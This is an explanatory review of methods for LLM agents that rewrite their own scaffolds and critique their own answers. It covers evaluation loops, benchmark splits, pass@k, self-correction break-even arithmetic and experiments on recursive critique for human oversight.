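# LLM agents that optimise their own scaffolds and critique their own work: methods, gains and limits

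## What does it mean for an LLM agent to optimise itself?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, millions or billions of numbers that its developer sets during training and that ordinary use does not change. On its own, the model cannot open files or run programs, and it retains nothing between calls. An LLM agent combines the model with software that supplies these abilities. The software sends the model its instructions, carries out the actions it requests, shows it the results and calls it again. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as an equation in which the agent is the LLM plus a "harness". When an agent optimises itself, it changes the harness. The agent, or another model working on its behalf, revises the instructions, tools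 and code around the model so that the same model does better on later tasks.

### One agent, one task

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, from the documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, describes a small job. A user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in auth.ts. The model first requests a run of the project's test command, and the program around it runs the command and returns output listing three failures. The model then requests to read the source file and its test file. Next it requests an edit to the source and a second test run, and all three tests pass. Finally, it sends the user a short message with no tool request, which ends the session because the program loops only while the model requests tools. The user can also cap the number of tool-using turns, and a cap of two would have stopped this session before the edit.

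A scaffold is the prompts, tools, memory, checks and control code around a model. GitHub calls the program's part in its own Copilot agent purely mechanical, since the program executes the tools and calls the model again, while the model decides when to stop. But someone chose which tools exist, what the instructions require, how much of a long error log reaches the model, and whether the model may say it has finished without having run the tests. These choices are also part of the scaffold. Many papers from 2026 use the word "harness" instead. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey by Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), notes both words and keeps "scaffold", which it splits into prompts, memory, tools and control logic.

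Scaffolds vary widely in size. The agent class in *mini-swe-agent*, a PyPI package from a Princeton and Stanford team, takes about 100 lines of Python. Its only tool is the command shell, and its only memory is a running list of everything that has happened so far. Production scaffolds do far more, and *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) sorts what they do into four editable components. One manages context, for instance by shortening old history before it overflows the model's input. A second controls the run, enforcing turn limits and breaking repetitive loops. A third translates the model's text into commands and formats the results. The fourth intercepts the model's attempt to stop, runs checks, and sends any failures back for repair.

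### The inner and the outer loop

In the auth.ts session, the agent changed a file but not its own configuration, so it would start a similar job with the same prompt and tools. Ren and colleagues count only durable changes to an agent's configuration as self-improvement. They exclude changes to the temporary state of a run, such as intermediate plans and accumulated dialogue.

Two loops follow from that distinction. *Turbo Harness* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an inner loop that runs the agent on a set of tasks and collects scores, failures and traces (full records of individual attempts). The outer loop uses this evidence to change the scaffold, which is then tested in the inner loop. The model that attempts the tasks is the executor, and the model or agent that reads past results and writes the changes is the proposer.

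Whether an agent can be said to optimise itself depends on which model proposes the changes to its scaffold. In *Self-Harness*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use one fixed model both to perform tasks under the current scaffold and to propose edits to it. Other systems, such as *Meta-Harness* (covered in full in a later section), use an outside coding agent, often a stronger one, to rewrite the scaffold. Shah and Kathrotia consider an outside proposer necessary when the model performing the tasks is small or specialised. Researchers call both arrangements self-improvement, but the term fits less well when a stronger model rewrites an agent's scaffold than when the agent rewrites its own.

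### What can change

The smallest thing an agent can revise is a single answer. After editing auth.ts, for example, it might reread the patch, find a fault and write a better patch. It can also revise its critique by checking whether the fault is real. These revisions usually don't outlast the task, so they aren't self-improvement under Ren and colleagues' definition. They still matter because a proposer in the outer loop also has to identify correctly what went wrong in failed work.

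A change to the prompt affects every later task. Suppose traces from fifty repairs show the agent repeatedly finishing without running the whole test suite. The proposer can add a line to the prompt telling it to do so. The agent may still ignore that line, but a change to the scaffold code can prevent the session from ending until the tests have run. Code can also create a tool, change what the agent remembers, or hand part of a job to a second agent.

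The last part an agent can change is the procedure that writes the changes, which consists of the proposer's own instructions and tools and its rule for picking an earlier version to build on. A proposer that is itself a program, and so can be rewritten, is called a meta agent. The idea long predates language models. Its best-known theoretical form is Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that rewrites any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite raises its expected reward.

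Scaffold changes of this sort are meta-learned in the sense that the improvement comes from many trials, as in ordinary machine learning, but is stored in text or code while the executor's weights stay fixed. Ren and colleagues call this structural meta-learning and distinguish it from reinforcement learning, which trains a model through reward. Standard reinforcement learning takes the available actions and observations as given and improves how the model chooses among the actions, whereas adding a tool or rewriting the memory changes the actions and observations themselves. Scaffold changes are also easier to inspect and undo, since a person can read the edited lines and restore the old ones. "Frozen" refers only to the executor. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, for example, train a small second model to write the scaffold edits.

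### The generic loop and its objective

Most of the systems in this literature are variants of one short procedure:

```
archive = [(h0, evaluate(M, h0, search_tasks))]

while evaluation budget remains:
    h      = propose(archive)               # read old code, scores, traces
    result = evaluate(M, h, search_tasks)   # run the executor, collect scores
    archive.append((h, result))             # record failures as well

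best = select(archive, validation_tasks)
report evaluate(M, best, held_out_tasks)
```

M is the frozen model, h0 the starting scaffold, and the archive a store of scaffold versions from which later ones can branch. Systems differ in how much of the archive the proposer can access, how many candidates it writes per round, and what happens to a candidate that scores badly. Some systems keep every version, while others apply an acceptance gate, a test that a change must pass before it becomes part of the working scaffold. *Self-Harness* compares each edited scaffold with the current one on two sets of tasks. It accepts an edit if the pass rate rises on at least one set and falls on neither, then merges the accepted edits into the next version.

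The loop is an attempt to solve an optimisation problem, which Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, state in nearly this form:

$$h^{*} = \arg\max_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; \tau \sim p_M(h,x)} \big[\, r(\tau, x) \,\big]$$

Here x is a task from the distribution D of tasks that matter, and τ is the trace that results when model M attempts x inside scaffold h. The function r scores the attempt. The best scaffold h* has the highest average score over tasks and over the randomness of the model, which may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Nobody can compute that average exactly. The search runs over programs, so there is no gradient to follow, and the proposer has to guess at an improvement and test it.

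Each trial runs the agent on many tasks, so the problem also has to account for computation. *VeRO* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026), a system for comparing coding agents as proposers, caps the number of evaluations and restricts which scaffolds are permitted. Without the second restriction, a proposer could "improve" the agent by switching it to a stronger model. Shah and Kathrotia add a limit on the tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) that the finished scaffold may use per task, and they include the acceptance gate in the problem.

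### Where the score comes from

Everything above depends on r. In most of this work, r is an external score, meaning a correctness signal from outside the model, such as unit tests, a simulator or human labels. In the auth.ts session, the agent ran the tests during the task and used their output as feedback, whereas a benchmark typically runs its own grading tests after the agent has stopped, and the agent may never see them. When a model has no external signal and revises its work using its own judgement, this is called intrinsic self-correction.

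Three benchmarks recur throughout:

- **Terminal-Bench** sets 89 command-line tasks, each with an instruction, a sealed software environment, a reference solution, tests, and limits on time and computing resources.
- **SWE-bench**, introduced in *SWE-bench* (2023), asks a model to edit a codebase so as to resolve a reported problem, and draws its 2,294 cases from real GitHub issues in 12 Python repositories.
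- **Polyglot** consists, as Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot* describes it, of 225 difficult programming exercises in six languages, with a second try after the model has seen the test errors from its first.

The version of a benchmark matters because some versions contain faulty tasks. Much of the work on SWE-bench uses SWE-bench Verified, a smaller subset that professional developers audited. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, which they repaired in version 2.1. In one of those tasks, the tests required a database file to stay identical byte for byte, but the instructions didn't mention this. A correct solution could therefore fail, and a proposer reading that failure would have drawn the wrong lesson. An external score is better evidence than a model's opinion of its own work, but it can still be wrong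 if the tests contain mistakes.

### Search, validation and held-out tasks

A search that tries many scaffolds will find some that score well by luck. Suppose it tries 60 scaffolds on 36 tasks, each scaffold has a true success rate of 50%, and their results vary independently. On average, the best scorer will solve about 25 of the 36 tasks, or 69%, despite being no better than the rest. The remedy is to divide the tasks into three sets. The proposer learns from the search set, whose scores and traces it may read. The selection rule uses the validation set to choose among the candidates. The held-out set is used only to measure the final choice, and neither the proposer nor the selection rule has access to it beforehand.

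Ursekar and colleagues enforce such a division in software, so the proposer cannot open the held-out tasks. In most of their experiments, they choose the version with the highest validation score. Zhang, Wang and colleagues split SWE-bench Verified into 251 issues for training, 99 for validation and 150 for the final test. The test issues come from the same repositories as the training issues, so they test the agent on new problems in familiar codebases.

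Terminal-Bench has only 89 tasks, which makes it hard to split, and papers differ in whether they do so. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) sets aside 53 of the tasks and balances both parts by difficulty. *Task-CoEvolve* (2026) uses all 89 for both the search and the final evaluation. The resulting score measures how well the search fitted those tasks, but it is much weaker evidence of performance on new ones.

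The label "held-out" also needs checking. In *Self-Harness*, the proposer never sees traces from the held-out tasks, but the acceptance gate uses their scores in every round. Strictly speaking, these tasks are a validation set, and the final score on them may be partly due to luck, as in the example above.

### One attempt or several

Because a model's output varies from run to run, a score also has to say how many attempts it allows. Pass@1 is the share of tasks that the agent solves in one attempt, and pass@k the share that it solves in at least one of k attempts. The usual way to estimate pass@k comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They make n attempts per task, with n at least as large as k, count the c that pass, and compute

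$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{tasks}}\left[\, 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k} \,\right]$$

The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the n all fail. If three of ten attempts pass, pass@1 is 30% and pass@5 is about 92%. Chen and colleagues show that treating the 30% as the exact success rate gives a biased estimate of pass@5, which in this example is only 83%.

The jump from 30% to 92% involves no improvement in the agent. Pass@k assumes, as Chen and colleagues put it, an oracle that knows the tests and picks out the successful attempt. A user without tests has five patches and no sure way to tell which one works. Polyglot's second try differs from pass@k because the model sees its errors first. Test-time scaling means spending more computation per task without changing the scaffold's design, for instance by sampling several attempts. It is the obvious rival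 to any elaborate improvement loop. The distinction is less clear when a new scaffold makes several attempts internally and submits one, since the result still counts as pass@1 even though each task uses more computation.

### Why interest rose in 2026

Earlier research on self-improving programs had to search through low-level code or raw network weights, where useful changes are rare. Language models made it possible to search in ordinary text. For some years, most automated work tuned prompts or the arrangement of several model calls, and left the runtime code to human engineers. Rewriting a whole scaffold is harder because the model proposing changes has to search source files and logs far larger than its input window, connect a failure to a design choice made many steps earlier, and produce code that still runs. Lee and colleagues think this became practical only after coding agents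 improved markedly around early 2026. Automation was also in demand because new models were arriving faster than engineers could retune scaffolds for them. Models differ in how they use tools and how they fail, so a scaffold tuned by hand for one may work poorly with the next.

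## Does a model give better answers after criticising them?

To revise a single answer by self-critique, a model writes a critique of it, then a new answer that takes the critique into account. This needs only two extra prompts and no training. It improves accuracy if it corrects more wrong answers than it spoils right ones. Whether it does depends on what information the model can use in its critique and how good the first answers were.

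### Self-Refine and Reflexion

Most later work builds on two methods from 2023. One is Self-Refine (Madaan et al., 2023), in which a single model drafts an answer, writes feedback on it, and rewrites the answer using that feedback. The model repeats this cycle several times. All the feedback comes from the model itself, a type that *More Yap Less Meaning* (Igitkhanian and Arakelyan, 2026) classifies as intrinsic.

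Reflexion, by Shinn and colleagues, has an agent attempt the same task several times and write notes on its failures between attempts. *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (Zhou, 2026) describes the loop as three components and a memory. An actor attempts the task, and an evaluator compares the result with the correct answer and returns a pass or a fail. After a fail, a reflector reads the trace and writes down what went wrong. The program stores that note in memory, and the actor reads it before the next attempt. In programming tasks, tests can replace the correct answer. A Reflexion agent therefore diagnoses its own failures but relies on an external score to detect them.

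Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, measured how much an outside signal matters. Their benchmark, CorrectBench, tests Reflexion with and without external tools such as search and code execution. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the models averaged 86.5% with no revision, 89.9% after Reflexion with tools, and 67.6% after Reflexion without them. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document, the corresponding figures were 80.8%, 88.0% and 69.5%. Tie and colleagues think weaker models got stuck on wrong answers when they had no tools. In a separate comparison on 150 competition problems from the MATH dataset, however, the version without tools scored 72.8% against a baseline of 68.5%.

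### Revision without a correct answer

Huang and colleagues argued in 2023 that several reported gains depended on information no user would have. The experimenters had used the correct answers to decide which outputs the model should revise, so it never revised a right answer. Without that information, self-correction could lower accuracy on reasoning problems. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, reanalyses their result for GPT-4 on 200 GSM8K problems. The model got 191 right at first and 183 after one round of unaided self-correction. When the program sent back only the wrong answers for revision, the model finished with 195 right.

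Nine answers were wrong at first, so the net loss of eight means that GPT-4 changed between 8 and 17 right answers to wrong ones. In the guided run, it couldn't turn right answers into wrong ones and was told which answers were wrong, but it got no hints about how to solve the problems. The gain of four therefore means that it corrected four of the nine wrong answers.

A 2024 survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, reached a similar conclusion. It found no earlier work in which prompting a model for feedback led to successful self-correction, except on tasks unusually well suited to it. Self-correction did work with reliable external feedback or with large-scale fine-tuning (further training on examples).

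In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested finding mistakes separately from correcting them. They told the model where the first wrong step was in a step-by-step solution and had it redo the solution from there. The gains on wrong answers outweighed the losses on right ones. Pointing the model to a random step helped much less. Models were poor at finding mistakes on their own, and Tyen and colleagues concluded that detection is the main bottleneck.

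In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models couldn't reliably recognise which of their own answers were right, and over repeated rounds they spoiled more answers than they fixed. *CyberCorrect* (2026) describes a correction system with several components. Removing its error detector lowered performance by 7.4 points, more than removing any other component.

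Zhou's experiment shows how a model can fail to benefit from accurate feedback because it misdiagnoses its errors. Zhou required Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to assign each failure to one of five error types before trying again. In 96 of 100 first diagnoses on hard HotpotQA questions, the model blamed the formatting of the answer, and on 58 questions it repeated the same formatting error until its attempts ran out. Accuracy was 38%, compared with 50% when the model wrote its reflections freely. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059). Zhou also chose the questions partly by whether the free-text version had solved them, which favours that version.

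### The break-even point

The objection and the successes fit into one calculation. Let p be the share of answers that are right before revision, c the chance that revision fixes a wrong answer, and d the chance that it spoils a right one. The accuracy after one revision is the right answers that survive plus the wrong answers that the model repairs:

$$p' = p(1-d) + (1-p)c$$

Subtracting p gives the change, (1 − p)c − pd. Revision therefore pays only when

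$$p < \frac{c}{c+d}$$

If c and d stay the same from round to round, this threshold is also where repeated revision ends up. Setting p′ equal to p and solving gives c/(c + d), and the distance from that limit shrinks by a constant factor each time:

$$p_t = \frac{c}{c+d} + (1-c-d)^t \left(p_0 - \frac{c}{c+d}\right)$$

If each revision fixes a given wrong answer with probability c = 0.20 and spoils a given right one with probability d = 0.04, accuracy approaches 0.833 with repeated revision. A model that starts at 0.80 rises to 0.808 after one revision and about 0.825 after five. A model that starts at 0.90 falls to 0.884 and then to about 0.850, because it has more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to fix.

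The requirement is much harder to meet when p is high. Reitich points out that c must exceed d by a factor of 3 when p is 0.75 and by a factor of 19 when p is 0.95. At 0.95, a reviser that fixed every wrong answer would still lower accuracy if it spoiled more than one in 19 right answers.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived this limit and tested it. They estimated the two rates from a single round of revision and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions closely matched the results of eight models on eight datasets. When they artificially changed the initial accuracy, the final accuracy stayed the same, as the formula requires. However, their prompt just asked the question again and showed the model only its latest answer. The input therefore had the same form in every round, which makes constant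 rates more likely than in a loop that accumulates critiques.

Breaking down the two rates shows where Tyen and colleagues' bottleneck enters. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) splits a repair into two events: the checker flags a wrong claim, and the rewrite then corrects it. Spoiling also takes two events, a false alarm and a rewrite that breaks the claim. Suppose the checker catches 25% of errors and the rewrite fixes 80% of those, which gives c = 0.20. Perfect rewriting would raise c only to 0.25 and the limit to 0.86. Catching 75% of the errors would raise c to 0.60 and the limit to 0.94, with d unchanged.

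Detecting an error isn't always enough to correct it. A model that never learned an obscure chemical fact can only guess again when told its claim is wrong, so the study's checker also supplies a reference value. Even with that value, frontier models lost a little accuracy on physical constants, where they had started almost perfect.

### Measured gains and losses

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, counted repairs and spoiled answers across 29 open-weight models. The tests were GSM8K, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and Corr2Cause (inferring causes from correlations). One unaided revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and test. BoolQ accounted for 20 of those losses, GSM8K for 10 and Corr2Cause for 9. Zhang's counts make it possible to work out the limit for individual cases:

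| Model and test | Before | c | d | c/(c+d) | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 64.6% | 43.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | 92.0% | 86.1% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | 93.6% | 87.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 86.5% | 88.2% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, GSM8K | 92.5% | 27.3% | 2.5% | 91.5% | 92.2% |

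In every row, accuracy moves towards its limit, as the arithmetic guarantees, so where the limits lie is more informative. Llama-3.1-70B repaired 122 answers on BoolQ, so it could clearly correct mistakes, but it started above its limit and spoiled 159 correct answers.

The most impressive gain in the table, Llama-3.1-8B's 25.5 points, is probably the least informative, because a weak first attempt can make almost any second attempt look valuable. In Tie and colleagues' tests, the same model scored 81.6% on GSM8K with no revision. In Zhang's test, its first answers were evidently much worse than it could produce, and the second pass recovered some of the difference. With the same c and d, a model starting at 81.6% would have ended at about 72%, though those rates would probably change too.

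The wording of the revision prompt also matters. Zhang gave 11 models the same initial BoolQ answers and five different instructions to reconsider them. All five lowered average accuracy, a neutral one the least. Pushing the models harder to change their answers increased the number of correct answers they made wrong by more than the number of wrong answers they corrected.

One remedy is to revise only some answers. Zhang trained a small classifier to decide whether to ask for a second response, based on features of the first such as the model's confidence. On BoolQ this raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 80.8% to 86.0%, whereas revising every answer would have cut it to 72.3%. But on Corr2Cause the classifier left Qwen3-Coder-30B at 56.1%, when revising every answer would have raised it to 83.7%. Zhang treats these results as exploratory because it can't be confirmed from the surviving records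 that the evaluation data were independent in every case.

CorrectBench provides the most favourable evidence. Tie and colleagues tested its prompting methods on about 100 questions from each of seven datasets and averaged the results over several models. Self-Refine raised accuracy from 75.1% to 81.8% on MATH, from 86.5% to 91.7% on GSM8K, and from 18.6% to 40.7% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three hard datasets with Chain-of-Verification, in which the model writes and answers questions that check its own draft. It repaired 40.8% of its wrong answers and spoiled 7.5% of its right ones. These two rates put the limit at about 84%, which leaves a lot of room for improvement on a test as hard as GPQA.

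The size of the GPQA gain still calls for caution. GPQA normally offers four options per question, so guessing scores 25%, and a baseline below that suggests the first-pass prompt or the answer format held the models back. On GSM8K, the model scored 92.0% when told to reason step by step, with no revision, which is about the same as Self-Refine. But the same instruction didn't improve GPQA scores, so it can't account for all of the benefit.

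A stricter test compares revision with a fresh attempt. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, gave five models and a group of non-experts the same questions twice, the second time with their earlier answer attached. On 709 multiple-choice mathematics questions, the non-experts' average accuracy rose from 83.0% to 88.0%. Over ten runs, four of the models did no better by revising than by answering afresh, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly worse. On a task of guessing a film's rating from a review, every model's squared error grew, by 5% to 29%, while the non-experts' fell by about 18%.

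Tao and colleagues argue that a model without external information can't reduce its uncertainty by rereading its own answer. This can't be the full explanation, since the people received no external information either and still improved. Rereading can help any reasoner that didn't use all the information in the question the first time. The experiment shows that these models, with these prompts, mostly failed to benefit from rereading in this way. People who revised the models' answers generally improved them or left them no worse, so the problem was how the models revised rather than the drafts.

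### When the feedback is good

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether detecting errors is the only obstacle to self-correction by telling a model what was wrong with its answers. A second model, GPT-4.1 mini, saw the correct answer and, where one existed, the full worked solution. It wrote feedback on each wrong answer, and a filter masked the final answer if the feedback revealed it. The solver had up to ten attempts and kept any answer that was right, so d was zero.

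Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds, then more slowly. Every solver levelled off below the accuracy it would have reached by using all the feedback. On AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, even the best models stayed 15 to 25 points short. On GPQA the shortfall was 3 to 8 points. With detailed feedback, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong.

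Jiang and colleagues then looked at the problems that Claude 3.7 Sonnet still got wrong after ten attempts, with and without its extended reasoning mode. Using another model as the annotator, they attributed 63% to 100% of these failures, depending on the dataset, to the solver not acting on clear and accurate feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of the labels they checked. Neither the solver's confidence nor its familiarity with the subject explained why it didn't act on the feedback. Sampling 25 new answers and discarding those it had already tried improved results further, but didn't close the gap.

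These plateaus conflict with the simplest version of the formula. When d is zero and c is constant, accuracy should climb to 100%, and it did when Yang and colleagues gave their models a perfect verifier. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, c must have fallen over the rounds, probably because the models corrected the easier questions early and the harder ones remained.

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) compares GPT-3.5 with a stronger DeepSeek model. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of those of DeepSeek, which more often made mistakes in setting up the problem. GPT-3.5's correction rate kept rising through the third round, to 68%, while DeepSeek's stopped rising after the first, at 20%. A stronger model may therefore be at a disadvantage in revision, because it has more right answers to spoil and its remaining errors are harder to fix.

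Small models struggle even to write the feedback. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan tested models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights on five reasoning benchmarks. After each wrong answer, the model saw its own reasoning and the correct answer, wrote itself a hint that didn't reveal the solution, and tried the question again with the hint. Average accuracy rose by only 4.4%, and gains tended to be smaller when hints were longer. Because only wrong answers got another try, some of that gain would have appeared without a hint. They reason that a model that can't explain its error when shown the correct answer is unlikely to explain it without seeing the answer. That seems fair for models of this size, but the results provide little evidence about larger ones.

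Agents that use tools often receive precise feedback from software. *CCTU* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 200 tasks that impose seven types of constraint on average, such as a cap on tool calls or a required order for them. A validator checks each step and explains any violation, and the agent can then try again. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65.4% of its violations, the highest rate among nine leading models released by early 2026. No other model reached 60%, and OpenAI's o3 corrected 18.6%.

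Correcting violations let the models complete more tasks. With extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 34.2% of the tasks if violations it later corrected are ignored, but only 14.8% without committing any. GPT-5.2 committed fewer violations and corrected fewer of them, and its figures were 24.5% and 18.2%. A scaffold that returns detailed errors therefore helps some models much more than others.

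External feedback can also make answers worse if it raises false alarms. *ExeCRE* (2026) compares methods for revising code and counts how often each one flags a working program as needing changes. Two rival methods did so on many problems. ExeCRE's own method, which uses the results of running the code to estimate whether a criticism is reliable, did so much less often. This lowered d in the formula, and the method's accuracy didn't drop in the early rounds.

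### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer and often check and revise it as they go, so an added round of critique repeats work they have already done. Tie and colleagues found little net change for DeepSeek-V3, which they class as a reasoning model because its developers trained it on the outputs of one. QwQ-32B gained considerably on most datasets, but its scores before revision were strikingly low, including 19.9% on HumanEval, a programming test.

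Tao and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 improved only from 94.8% to 95.3% on the mathematics questions and did worse on a test of reasoning about time. They report the same pattern in GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2. Zhang found that Phi-4-reasoning-plus gave a net four fewer correct answers on GSM8K's 1,319 questions, though about half of the initial reasoning traces hit a length limit before they finished. The same model gained 7.3 points on Corr2Cause, where it started at 64%. The same break-even rule seems to apply to these models as to the others, and on the easier tests they start close to their limit.

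Extended reasoning doesn't reliably improve how models respond to feedback, either. In *CCTU*, it noticeably raised the correction rates of four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, but not those of the rest. Some models had lower correction rates with it on, and Ye and colleagues suggest that these models used the extra reasoning to defend a mistaken approach.

### Training a model to correct itself

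Training can change a model's c and d, but prompting cannot. Kumar and colleagues showed in 2024 that fine-tuning on examples in which a right answer follows a wrong one works badly. *MM-ReCoder* (2026) summarises two reasons. The mistakes in the examples differ from those the trained model goes on to make, and the model's behaviour tends to collapse into a single habit instead of genuine correction. SCoRe, the method Kumar and colleagues developed, uses two stages of reinforcement learning over successive attempts, so that the model trains on its own mistakes and is rewarded according to the outcome.

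Later methods train checking and repair more explicitly. *S²R* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to verify and correct its own solutions. In one experiment with Llama-3.1-8B as the base model, verifying a solution by solving the problem again gave the right verdict 80.1% of the time, compared with 65.7% for inspecting the existing solution. Models also tended to solve the problem again even when the prompt told them not to. Much apparent self-criticism may therefore consist of making a second attempt and comparing the answers.

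Reinforcement learning is also limited by a shortage of successful corrections to reward. *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation* (2026) reports that models in ordinary training rarely turn a wrong answer into a right one. They also rarely turn a right answer into a wrong one, because they settle into repeating their first response. This keeps d near zero, but it keeps c near zero too. The paper proposes pairing up attempts so that training contains more successful corrections.

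*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) first trains a model to prefer correct steps, then trains it to mark a faulty step and write a replacement in the middle of a solution. A model that can't yet judge individual steps learns little from being asked to judge and rewrite them at once, since errors in one task compound errors in the other.

CorrectBench includes some trained correctors, but it compares models from different families with a single baseline figure, so differences from the baseline mix the effect of training with the effect of the underlying model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a method called SuperCorrect scored 70.2% on MATH, against a baseline of 41.7%, while Llama 2 7B with another method scored 41.2% on GSM8K, against 56.8%.

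Training answers part of Huang and colleagues' objection, which concerned models guided only by a prompt. A trained corrector can revise without seeing the correct answer because it learned from correct answers during training. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reviews this work and identifies feedback on outcomes as what makes the training effective. The external signal therefore comes from the training data instead of being supplied during use, and it is still unknown how far the resulting judgement extends to tasks without known answers. Training that also improves first answers raises the standard for revision, because a model that is already right 95% of the time has few errors to fix and must spoil very few correct answers if revision is to help.

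## Does criticising the critique add anything?

A critique can miss a real error, or it can report an error that isn't there and lead the model to make a correct answer wrong. One proposed remedy is to critique the critique (a second-order critique), then critique the result, and so on. A further level helps only if it catches mistakes made at lower levels, and it can add mistakes of its own.

### The case for longer chains

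Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, propose that a critique is easier to judge than the answer it reviews, and that a critique of the critique is easier still, with the pattern continuing at each further level. They start from the common view that checking a solution is easier than producing one. A critique also has to be produced, so checking it should be easier than writing it, and the same reasoning applies at the next level. In their example, reviewing a difficult proof from scratch is hard, but a critique has already picked out the key steps, so a second reviewer can concentrate on those. If this is right, people could supervise models whose work they can't check directly.

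In Wen and colleagues' procedure, two people or two runs of a model answer a question. A critic reads both answers, with their reasoning, and gives its own answer. A second-order critic reads all of this plus a rival critique, and a third-order critic also reads two second-order critiques. Every level ends in an answer to the original question, and Wen and colleagues measure the accuracy of that answer. This is an indirect test, since a second-order critic could score well by solving the question again without judging the critiques correctly.

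Longer chains of critique also take more work. A second-order critique requires two answers and two critiques, for a total of five pieces of work. The same effort could instead produce a majority vote among five answers, or among three critiques of the same two answers. The extra level is worthwhile only if it beats those votes.

### People judging people

Wen and colleagues recruited 32 people with bachelor's degrees, most of them experienced data annotators, and gave them five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions. The table shows the percentage correct.

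| Task | Answer | Critique | Second-order critique | Vote of five answers | Vote of three critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 55.8 | 60.8 |
| School mathematics | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 81.8 | 86.6 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 78.7 | 84.4 | 79.7 | 84.4 |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0 | 75.0 | 79.7 | 78.1 | 77.1 |
| Civil service exam | 69.7 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 83.6 | 84.9 |

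Second-order critiques beat a vote among answers on every task, by 1.6 to 8.8 points. They beat a vote among critiques by only 0 to 4.0 points, and a single question accounts for 1.6 points. Most of the benefit came from the first critique.

Two tasks included a third-order critique, which takes seven pieces of work. It scored 67.2% on English reading and 93.8% on mathematics, compared with 63.3% and 91.2% for the best vote at equal effort. The higher-level critics also did more than adopt the most common earlier answer. On mathematics, a second-order critic who did only that would have scored 81.3% instead of 90.6%.

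People also grew more confident at higher levels of critique and usually took less time. On Chinese reading, the average time fell from 17.8 minutes for an answer to 10.3 minutes for a second-order critique. This fits the hypothesis, but anyone given several worked solutions to a question should need less time for it anyway.

### People judging models

For the second experiment, Wen and colleagues chose harder mathematics and English questions, on which two sizes of the model Qwen2.5 did better than the participants. The model wrote the answers and the lower levels of critique, and a person supplied the last level.

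| Task and model | Model's answers | People alone | People as critics | As second-order critics | As third-order critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 46.1 | 43.8 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
| Mathematics, 72B | 63.3 | 43.8 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
| English, 7B | 52.3 | 34.4 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| English, 72B | 65.6 | 34.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 | 71.9 |

In 10 of the 12 comparisons, people were more accurate than the model output they were judging. This is encouraging for supervision, because the same people, working alone, did worse than the models. The evidence that adding further levels of critique helps is weaker. Accuracy fell between second-order and third-order critique in three of the four settings, and in the fourth, second-order critique had done worse than first-order critique. The results also don't compare critique with a vote that takes equal effort.

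Wen and colleagues also left out questions that the model always got right or always got wrong. Leaving out the ones it always got wrong matters here, because a model's critiques are most likely to repeat errors that appear in all of its answers.

### Models judging themselves

When models did the work at every level, critiques of any order mostly failed to improve on the models' first answers across five datasets. Wen and colleagues then looked only at hard questions, defined as those a model had answered correctly at least once but less than 70% of the time. On these questions, critiques improved on first answers, but further levels of critique added little. For Qwen2.5-14B, third-order critiques were 0.4 to 1.3 points more accurate than ordinary critiques on four datasets and 0.9 points less accurate on the fifth. For Gemma 2 9B, they were less accurate on four of the five.

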